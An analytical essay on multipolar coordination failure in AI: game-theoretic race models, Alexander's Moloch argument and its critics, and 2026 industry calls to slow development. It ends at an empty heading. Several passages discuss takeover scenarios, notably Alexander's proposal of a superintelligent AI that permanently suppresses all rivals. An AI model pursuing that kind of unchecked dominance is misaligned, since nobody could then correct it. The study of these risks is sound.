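# Multipolar Coordination Failure as a Distinct Category of AI Catastrophe

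## What multipolar failure means and the games behind it

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), multipolar coordination failure is the idea that competition among several developers, states or AI systems could end in a catastrophe that none of them wants. A mild version of the problem came up at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, said that he too preferred the slower timeline, but neither man offered to slow down on his own.

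When the moderator suggested that Amodei could simply slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if the contest were only between them. Elementary game theory has a counterpart to each of these two situations.

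### Terms

The word "multipolar" comes from international relations. The wiki of the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes unipolar, bipolar and multipolar systems, with one, two, or more than two centres of power, and notes that "multipolar" is also used loosely for anything that is not unipolar. The looser use suits AI better. A world is multipolar when two or more actors, such as two evenly matched developers, hold comparable AI power, and unipolar when one actor holds decisive power. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a still broader definition, which covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

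The extreme unipolar case is a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent agencies may never solve, but he allows that a singleton could also be bad. The one remaining actor in a unipolar world has no rivals to race against, but the outcome then depends on what that actor wants.

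A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together, and that comes about because each acts alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe how the United States and China could get stuck in one: neither can change its strategy without losing out, though both would gain if they changed together. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is their term for AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.)

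An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the group whose choices cause it. AI Impacts' wiki page *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of companies that could use less dangerous pesticides but would lose business to a cheaper seller if they did. AI might make this worse by finding pesticides whose harms are harder to trace. The companies may be content with the outcome, and a deal among them would not have to protect anyone else. An AI race can involve both problems, since developers may come to regret it and the public bears much of the risk without making any of the choices.

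An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* (2015) uses nearly the same wording, with "irreversible global catastrophe" in place of the loss of prospects. Even a deep financial crash would not qualify if people could recover from it.

Single-single alignment means that one AI system does what its one user or owner wants. At the opposite extreme is multi-multi delegation, in which many people hand tasks to many AI systems that interact with each other. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a forum post, credits the distinction to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch thinks that the multi-multi case could end in disaster for a society even if every system serves its own user faithfully.

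### Two games for two developers

Take two developers, A and B, who must each choose without knowing what the other will do. "Careful" means holding a new system back until the safety work is complete, and "fast" means skipping some of that work to get there first. In each cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B careful | B fast |
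|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Going fast is better for A in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Both developers going fast is an equilibrium, because either one would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to careful alone. Both being careful is not, because either one could rise from 3 to 4 by going fast. The outcomes in which only one developer is careful are not equilibria either, because that developer could rise from 0 to 1 by going fast. *Moloch*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry on bad equilibria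 of this kind, gives the example of scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with each other, end up with no more money than before, and would each have a reason to break a promise to cap the hours.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It differs from the table above in one payoff:

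| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Beating a careful rival now brings 2 instead of 4. One way to arrive at that figure is to suppose that a developer who rushes runs a real risk of disaster with its own system, and that this risk eats up half the prize. If B is careful, A does best by being careful as well, and if B goes fast, A does best by going fast. So the game has two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both fast. (A third, in which each picks at random with even odds, matters less here.)

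A short calculation shows why the two games need different remedies. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from going fast, so being careful is better when *p* exceeds 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful still yields 3*p*, but going fast yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Going fast is therefore better by 1 whatever *p* is, so A would gain from it even if certain that B would be careful.

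Promises and inspections can therefore solve a stag hunt, because A only needs a reason to believe that B will be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need to be backed by a penalty. If a regulator deducts 2 points from whoever goes fast, going fast scores 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while being careful scores 3 and 0. Being careful now scores higher whatever the rival does, as it would with any penalty above 1 point. The regulator still needs inspections to detect who goes fast.

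Repeating the game can sometimes keep developers careful without a regulator. Suppose each round counts δ times as much as the one before, and each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer who cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while mutual care gives each developer 3 every round, so cheating is the worse choice when δ exceeds 1/3. In the simplest version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, however, the two countries choose once and exactly one of them develops AGI, so there are no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

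Caution can also require more trust than the table suggests. If falling behind would ruin a careful developer, so that the 0 becomes −3, *p* has to exceed 4/5. With four developers who decide independently, if caution benefits them only when all four are careful, each of the others has to be about 79% likely to be careful. A single player with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma goes fast regardless, which gives the rest reason to go fast too, since that is the best reply to a fast rival in either table. Amodei described something close to this at Davos, where he thought he could reach an agreement with Hassabis but saw no way to bind competitors abroad.

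Which table a real race resembles depends largely on how the prize for coming first compares with the danger of rushing. Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They assume in their model that both countries hold the same beliefs about the risk, but real rivals may well disagree about it.

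Public statements are weak evidence of which game AI developers are playing, because players in either game would want everyone to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support work on the missing technical and governance tools. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.

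*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the plan that set off the September endorsements, contains remedies for both games. For the stag hunt, it proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and he expected some of that to need government support. One reason, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight, is that a court could treat a pact among rivals to slow down as an agreement to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is a legal mandate, and by November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was setting out principles for legislation. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes Amodei as writing that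 "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. If he is right, the big developers want shared limits partly because the limits would hurt others more. However, Ya Libnan also reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first large stage of building a model) for its next model by six weeks, with no law requiring it. A developer in a strict one-shot prisoner's dilemma would not do that. But six weeks is a short time, and many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believed that their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release. That belief would make going fast less attractive whatever rivals did.

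### Three claims

People who write about multipolar failure often fail to distinguish three claims. The causal claim is that competition can produce catastrophe. The classification claim is that such a catastrophe differs in kind from misalignment, misuse and accident. The priority claim is that work on cooperation should come before, or alongside, work on aligning single systems.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an August 2024 list from AI Impacts, offers two routes for the causal claim. Competition can select for whatever behaviour survives best, whether or not anybody likes the result, or it can put well-meaning actors in a position where the best strategy for each is risky for all, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. On both routes, AI makes the competition more intense. The list also raises two objections. The first is that nobody knows whether AI will intensify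 or ease the world's many competitive situations. More information about who is ahead, for instance, could calm an arms race. The second is that AI Impacts knows of no case in which dynamics like these led to an outcome on the scale of an existential catastrophe. So the causal claim needs an argument that AI makes competition worse and another that the harm could reach that scale.

An early economic model shows how wide the gap between those two arguments can be. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, asked what happens when machines can replace human workers. In his simplest version, total labour is the sum of human and machine labour, and competition sets every worker's wage at the value one more worker would add. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers and wages rise with output. Once machine workers are cheap enough to be worth building, their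 numbers grow as fast as demand allows and wages fall with the price of computers, possibly below what a human needs to live. With parameters Hanson calls conservative, output then grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%. Whether this competition is catastrophic depends on who owns the capital. People who depend on wages do very badly, but average human income can still rise quickly if humans keep a fixed share of the capital.

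The classification claim depends on what happens after everyone goes fast. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers do not want, misuse means that somebody turns a system to harmful ends, and an accident means that a system fails without anyone intending harm. If a hurried developer releases a poorly tested system and then loses control of it, competition explains the hurry, but the disaster itself is misalignment. Amodei described this kind of fear at Davos when he worried that developers would "go so fast that there's no guardrails". He can have that fear and accept the causal claim while rejecting the classification claim.

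The case for a separate category is stronger if catastrophe could happen even when every system obeys its owner. Examples are scarce. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* reports that Critch draws an analogy to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and sent the US stock market into a sudden plunge. A reader replied that the near misses of the nuclear age would be a better example. The post concludes that nobody has yet given a compelling account of why interactions among many aligned AIs would be catastrophic. AI Impacts lists multi-agent dynamics separately from misaligned agents and dangerous tools, but warns that its entries often do not describe independent scenarios. One reader of the list suggested that it would be more practical to distinguish the types by what would prevent them.

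By that standard the priority claim looks less clear-cut, because alignment research can ease a coordination problem and cooperation can help alignment research. A law that punishes haste changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but so would a quick and reliable method of making systems safe, because a careful developer would then lose little time to a fast one. Amodei wants the slowdown mainly to give alignment research more time, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He gives cooperation high priority without treating multipolar failure as a separate kind of catastrophe. In the discussion under *Eight claims*, one reader granted that coordination among AI systems might be the more important problem, and that this could change what a person chooses to work on, but denied that it changes what the field of AI alignment should do.

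The idea developed over two decades. Hanson's 2001 paper analyzed the economics of competition among machine workers, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) included a chapter on multipolar scenarios. Also in 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", and Alignment Forum contributors still use "Moloch" as a name for competitive traps. Critch's post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", published on 31 March 2021, argued that such competition could lead to human extinction with no single culprit.

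## The argument that unchecked competition destroys what people value

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argues that technology makes competition worse and that the damage could amount to a catastrophe. The title refers to Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for much of what is cruel in modern civilization. Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor for a system that everybody hates and nobody controls.

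A good deal of the essay is poetry and mythology, but the argument underneath has five steps:

1. When people compete for one thing, such as profit or military strength, anyone who gives up some other value to get more of it gains an advantage.
2. Rivals then have to make the same sacrifice or lose their place. Once all of them have made it, nobody is ahead any more and the value is gone.
3. Four things limit this process today: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competitors often win by satisfying people, and coordination.
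4. Technology creates new opportunities for sacrifice and weakens the four restraints.
5. Without an extraordinary effort to prevent it, competition will therefore end up destroying everything people value.

Alexander calls the situation in the first two steps a multipolar trap and gives fourteen examples. In ten of them, including sweatshops, arms races and cancer, he thinks competition can become so fierce that whoever refuses the sacrifice does not survive. In the other four, which include American college education and subsidies to corporations, the usual result is waste that no individual has a reason to stop.

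### The fish farms

The most quantitative example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month before pollution losses. Every farm produces waste that lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1 a month. With all thousand polluting, each farm loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. Then somebody invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install one, and each now earns $700 a month.

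A farmer whom Alexander calls Steve gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so his profit rises to $999, while everyone else's falls to $699. The others see how well he is doing and start to copy him. Monthly profits then change like this:

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
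| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer earns $299 more by not filtering, however many others filter, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. That gain is much smaller than the $999 that each switched-off filter costs the other 999 farms together. Once more than 300 farms have stopped filtering, even those farms earn less than the $700 they earned before anyone stopped.

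When 400 farmers have stopped filtering, Steve asks everyone to sign a pact to filter. He has no reason to switch his own filter back on first, because that would cut his profit from $600 to $301. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the signatories earn $699. They envy him, some of them disconnect their filters, and the pact fails as the original arrangement did. A selfish farmer may well want a pact, but he would rather be the only one outside it. Steve's pact fails because it has no penalty. A fine of $300 a month would be enough to sustain it, provided that somebody could find out who was not filtering and make them pay.

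Another of Alexander's examples concerns rats on an island that has run out of spare food. One sect of rats gives up making art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no artistic rats are left. The fish farmers can see what they are doing, but no rat has to decide that art is not worth the trouble, or even notice that it is disappearing. Art disappears through selection rather than through the incentives that drive the farmers, and a remedy that works by changing people's minds may do nothing about selection.

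### What holds competition back

Alexander names four restraints to explain why traps like these, if they are so common, have not already reduced everyone to subsistence. One is spare resources, which allow people to do things that do not help them compete. He compares the present age to the arrival of a dead whale on the sea floor, where the first animals to find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the food. Another is physical limits, which make some sacrifices counterproductive, since a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them.

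The need to satisfy people restrains competition most visibly in markets. The owners of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be desperate to undercut their rivals, but they still have to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Coordination can also restrain competition, though Alexander thinks it requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments have both, and so do students who shun classmates for cheating.

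He then considers how technology affects each of these. Machines that need no food or sleep remove the physical limit on how hard an owner can drive a workforce. Minds that can copy themselves remove the limit on how fast a population can grow, and fast enough growth soon uses up any surplus. The plantation needs willing workers only until a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. If machines eventually do every job better than people, businesses will have no use for most people as workers, and people without wages will have little to spend as customers.

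His case is least settled on coordination as a restraint. He grants that the internet helps people organize, but he worries about markets that no government can trace or shut down. He also points out that a superintelligence would have more power than everyone else combined, so nobody could make it keep an agreement.

The point about workers seems to me the most solid part of this argument, because it requires only a cheap substitute for labour.

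Alexander concedes, however, that the robots' owners might do well, as owners of capital can in Hanson's 2001 model.

### Selection among digital minds

Hanson also concluded, in a remark quoted by AI Impacts, that "machine intelligence has Malthusian implications for population and wages". In a Malthusian economy, any rise in income leads to population growth, until each worker is back at subsistence. Humans have escaped this for now. José Luis Ricón points out on his blog Nintil that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below two children per woman. But growth in the number of machine workers does not depend on people wanting children. A machine worker's owner will make another copy whenever the copy would earn more than it costs to run, so the number of workers can keep rising until wages have fallen to that cost. This provides an economic mechanism for Alexander's rat example, although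 Hanson's model does not specify what the machine workers would be like.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined human minds running as software, able to hire specialized modules for arithmetic, language, or even decisions about their personal lives. A mind that insisted on doing such things itself would be like a person who grows their own vegetables, and more efficient rivals would gradually outcompete it. The economy might end up consisting of modules that are not conscious. In another of his scenarios, the minds stay conscious but lose humour, play and art. These may have evolved partly as ways to show off one's qualities, and digital minds might find more efficient ways to prove theirs.

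In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a society of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander quotes the passage and treats consciousness as the last thing left to sacrifice. Bostrom adds that the loss could happen without poverty or visible cruelty, while the economy boomed.

Bostrom's scenarios assume that consciousness and enjoyment take resources to maintain, which nobody can yet check. If the most competitive kinds of intelligence automatically include them, selection would preserve them. Selection also needs time, and enough difference between competitors for those without these traits to outcompete the rest. He presented the scenarios as possibilities to guard against, not as forecasts.

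### A single power as the way out

If competition destroys what people value, ending it in only one place may not be enough to stop the loss. Alexander considers a well-run society that isolates itself, bans dangerous research and controls its markets. Outsiders who do none of this can still threaten it with their armies, cheaper goods or technological disasters. The society can lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more of its wealth on protecting itself.

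Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2004, arguing that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. This would require a singleton, which could be a democratic world government. Alexander's candidate is what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and permanently suppresses all rivals. He hopes that AI will improve itself so quickly that one system gets far ahead of the rest. He thinks humanity would be "super-doomed" if several systems reached superintelligence together.

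However, nobody could correct the single power if it turned out badly. Alexander admits that a society under human rulers can have everything coordinated from above, "but then you risk Stalin". An AI could be worse, because it would not grow old or depend on generals who might desert it. A reader commenting on *Mazes Sequence Roundup: Final Thoughts and Paths Forward* points out that sufficiently strong pressure to optimize for one thing destroys other values whether or not the pressure comes from competition. Alexander describes the same danger, since he thinks the other likely ending for humanity is a lone superintelligence that converts everything into something worthless, such as paper clips.

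So his escape works only if somebody first solves the alignment problem well enough to trust the resulting AI with everything. Anyone who doubts this is possible has reason to look harder at ways of living with competition.

### Are people selfish enough for the argument?

Ricón's reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, mainly disputes the second step, in which rivals have no choice but to follow. Ricón believes that the pessimistic conclusion depends on assuming people are 100% selfish, and that assuming 95% instead would be enough to avoid much of it. People cooperate with their friends and family even when they lose something by it. Most real dilemmas are also repeated, which gives people a reason to maintain a good reputation. He cites an experiment in which prisoners often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

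For the fish farms, he proposes a court-enforced contract that takes effect only once all thousand farmers have signed. This removes the incentive to free-ride as Mike does. He earns $700 if he signs but nothing if he refuses, because the contract then lapses and nobody earns anything. Once he has signed, he faces a fine for as long as he leaves his filter off.

The contract is a good answer, but the slight unselfishness contributes less to it than Ricón suggests. Suppose that a farmer minds a dollar lost by a neighbour as much as he would mind losing five cents himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999, which he feels as a loss of about $50. He switches it off. He would have to care about his neighbours at a rate of roughly 30 cents on the dollar before he left it running for their sake. (The same 5% would go further where a single decision hurts many more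 people.)

Selection makes unselfishness still less reliable. If farms with low profits close and the most profitable ones buy them up, generous farmers will go out of business first. A contract with a fine protects them because it stops anyone from profiting by being less generous. But a court that enforces agreements is an example of what Alexander means by coordination, so on this point the two writers disagree less about whether traps exist than about how readily people can create ways out of them.

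Ricón also sees a problem with his own solution. A stubborn farmer might demand a payment from each of the others before he signs. Total profits would still be $700,000 a month, but he would take a much larger share. A court would have to decide whether he had the right to pollute, and rival states have no court above them to settle such a question.

Ricón's evidence from actual economies may damage Alexander's argument more than the contract does. If jurisdictions had to keep cutting standards to attract business, the world would have very little regulation by now. He cites studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution control or environmental certification, though he accepts some evidence of one in labour protection. This suggests that ordinary traps exist in some industries but not others, and that each case needs its own investigation.

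Ricón does not claim that the same holds for advanced AI. He complains that Alexander mixes problems people know how to solve, such as polluted lakes, with problems nobody knows how to solve, and he puts both competing digital minds and a hostile superintelligence in the second group. He offers no solution to either, saying only that people are fairly safe until they arrive. His criticism of Alexander's method is fair, because the example of a thousand fish farmers tells us little about minds that can copy themselves. But he concedes that the problems that matter most to anybody worried about extinction are unsolved.

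### Why so much value is still standing

Another objection to the argument is that sacrificing a value does not always help a competitor. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this in a LessWrong post. He distinguished contests that a competitor can win by excelling at one thing from contests that require a minimum of several. If voters require some substance as well as a good appearance, a political party can neglect substance but cannot drop it altogether.

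Armstrong also thought that information could protect people. Alexander had imagined coffee growers using a pesticide that poisons customers without their knowledge, and Armstrong replied that the growers would suffer once journalists or bloggers found out. One reader objected that American food companies had lobbied for laws to stop activists from filming how the companies treat animals. If so, companies can coordinate too, and may do so to remove a restraint that was protecting everyone else.

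In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz begins by observing that kingdoms do not reliably expand until they collapse and that coffee is not routinely poisoned. He thinks people who despair over Alexander's essay assume that competitors must make any sacrifice that brings an advantage, as if all competition were perfect. In a perfectly competitive market, firms have no money to spare for anything except staying in business.

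Mowshowitz's follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, agrees that perfect competition would eliminate everything that doesn't help competitors win, and even calls this "mathematically true". But it argues that competition must be imperfect, because plenty of value remains. Mowshowitz accepts the first two steps of the argument as a description of an extreme case and denies that the real world is close to it.

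Alexander could agree with nearly all of this, since his four restraints are all ways in which competition is imperfect. The disagreement is about whether these imperfections will last. An example from AI Impacts shows how AI might remove one of them. Shoppers today do not have the attention to compare every price, which leaves companies some room to treat their employees better than they have to. If AI tools compared all products instantly, only the cheapest seller might survive, and many workers could be worse off so that customers could save a few cents.

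Still, Mowshowitz's observation should count as some evidence against the fourth step. The Industrial Revolution, the biggest burst in centuries of rapid technological change, took much of the world out of Malthusian poverty, so technology has created surplus as well as using it up. Alexander answers that this surplus is temporary, a "dream time" in Hanson's phrase, and will end when new minds become cheap to copy. He may be right, but his prediction then depends on a break with the recent past.

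### How bad, and in which direction?

AI Impacts objects that no known case of destructive competition has been bad enough to threaten humanity. This objection applies to the argument's last step, since a polluted lake and an unpleasant job are far less serious than extinction. Defenders can reply that nobody would have survived to record a case that ended in extinction, and that every recorded case happened while the restraints were still working. Both replies are sound, but they mean that history cannot confirm the conclusion. Any estimate of the scale of the danger has to rest on theory, particularly the assumption that digital minds would compete without limit.

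The other objection from AI Impacts is that AI might ease destructive competition, which challenges the claim that technology weakens the restraints on it. Better information could calm a race, because racing is only worthwhile for rivals when they are uncertain enough about who will win. AI agents that help respond to a nuclear attack could make the nuclear balance either more or less stable.

Alexander's best response is that better tools for cooperation help only people who still have the power to enforce their agreements. Better monitoring would let the fish farmers catch Mike within the hour, and they could fine him because they outnumber him and have a court. Once machines do most of the work and control most of the force, people may see exactly who is breaking an agreement but be unable to do anything about it. Improvements in coordination would therefore have to come while people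 still have the power to enforce agreements.

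## The argument that racing developers cut safety

AI developers are people who can still make and enforce agreements, but they may already be in a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety standards for fear of losing to whoever lowers them first. The argument assumes only that careful work takes time and that coming first is worth a great deal, so it does not depend on Alexander's digital minds.

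Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such a race. The models cannot show how likely a disaster is, because their makers choose the numbers that go in. They are more useful for showing what would make developers more or less careful. Their results differ on some points, including whether it helps for developers to know how far along their rivals are.

### How much safety would a team give up to win?

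*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

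A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number µ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

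If five teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and none knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 20% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005*s*. But in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now one point more likely, so it loses 0.002. The cut benefits the team as long as *s* is above 0.4. Every team therefore cuts safety until *s* is 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%.

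In general, teams with no information choose *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the outcome worse. With two teams in the same example, both choose complete safety, because a team with a 50% chance of winning has more to lose from making its AI dangerous.

The outcome with five teams is a coordination failure. Each team's expected payoff is 0.08, a fifth of the 40% chance that the winner's AI works. If all five had kept to complete safety, each would still have won a fifth of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.20. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula in which each team's expected payoff rises in proportion to expected safety. All the teams would therefore gain from a binding promise to be careful if they made it before anyone knew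 who was ahead.

### The effect of knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
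| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, giving teams information about their capabilities never makes the race safer. A team that knows nothing about its position chooses a safety level that makes sense on average across the positions it might hold. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about being overtaken by a team close behind.

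The size of the lead then determines how careful the leader can be without giving the second team a reason to challenge it. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can win only by dropping to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.2, which is half of 0.4, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the second team would do better by trying to win. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a large lead, even though the same team wins both.

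When enmity and µ are both low, public information is safer than private information, as the last row of the table shows, so more information is not always worse. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

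Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They doubted anyone could do much to change what teams know. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Teams that can compare working systems have lost much of the protection that this ignorance provided.

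### When two firms would rather slow down

Unlike the teams in that model, which choose only once, real developers can watch their rivals and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. The paper, published in September 2026, opens with Amodei's call to pace the frontier, which he had made shortly before.

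At each moment, each firm picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents something like the state of alignment research or institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard, meaning a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. The hazard can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove it at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

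A firm's profit grows at a rate α from its own progress and shrinks at a rate β from its rival's. If both firms race at full speed, both profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace themselves, which means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no risk. Racing therefore earns each of them (1 − *g*)(α − β) of extra growth. Starting from the threshold, joint pacing pays the firms at least as much as joint racing when

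effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise over time.

Suppose α − β is 0.10, so racing makes profits grow by 10% a year, and *g* is 0.5, so safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Pacing then halves profit growth to 5%. The condition implies that the firms will accept this only if racing carries an effective hazard of at least 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5% a year.

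If the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, racing forever is worth more than pacing forever only when the constant annual hazard is below 5%. Pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + hazard), which is 12.5 times current annual profit at a hazard of 3%, 10 times at 5%, and 7.7 times at 8%.

### A danger the firms would agree to

At a hazard of 3% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 26%, and both firms would still rather race than pace. Neither is trapped, because both would turn down a pact to pace even if a trustworthy referee offered to enforce it. Relaxing antitrust law to permit such a pact would not change their minds.

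The problem below the 5% line is therefore an externality. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the firms' lost profit, and they note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted society's losses. The public's losses from a disaster that killed many people would far exceed two companies' earnings. Making the firms bear more of those losses, or limiting their speed by law, could help here, but measures that only help the firms trust each other could not.

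Fudenberg and Koh find a second, higher cutoff at (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, for example, this is 15% a year. Between 5% and 15%, both firms would be better off pacing, but two outcomes can sustain themselves, one where both firms pace and one where both race. As in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other to pace. If a firm slows down while its rival always races, it gives up the growth from its own progress, and the rival's progress harms it just as much as before. In return, it gets only a period of safety that ends when the rival overtakes it.

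A firm can lose little by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead races at once, even though slowing until its rival catches up would earn it only about 1.5% less (0.3396 units instead of 0.3448). If both firms end up racing in this middle region, they have a coordination failure in the strict sense, and the public also bears the externality.

Above 15%, pacing can still sustain itself, but a policy of always racing cannot. A firm in the lead would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because the time without risk is worth more to the firm than the lead it gives up.

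Faster safety research also makes restraint more attractive. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms give up less growth by pacing, and the 5% cutoff falls to 2%. But if safety has already fallen far behind, the leading firm races forever, even under the strategy that otherwise leads to pacing, because waiting would mean a long loss of growth with the danger still present.

### Hidden models

Developers often have stronger systems inside the company than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a delay between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys it, which is when its rival first sees it. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a permanent lead, so the threat of a later race does less to deter it from racing now.

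With the figures above and a constant hazard of 6% a year, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is about one year or less. At 8%, they can tolerate a delay of about three years. Below 5%, pacing would not be worthwhile even if everything were visible, and above 15%, the firms can sustain it whatever the delay. So secrecy matters most between 5% and 15%, where cooperation is worthwhile but a long enough delay can end it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, which is close to the first step in Amodei's plan.

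### The race game with human players

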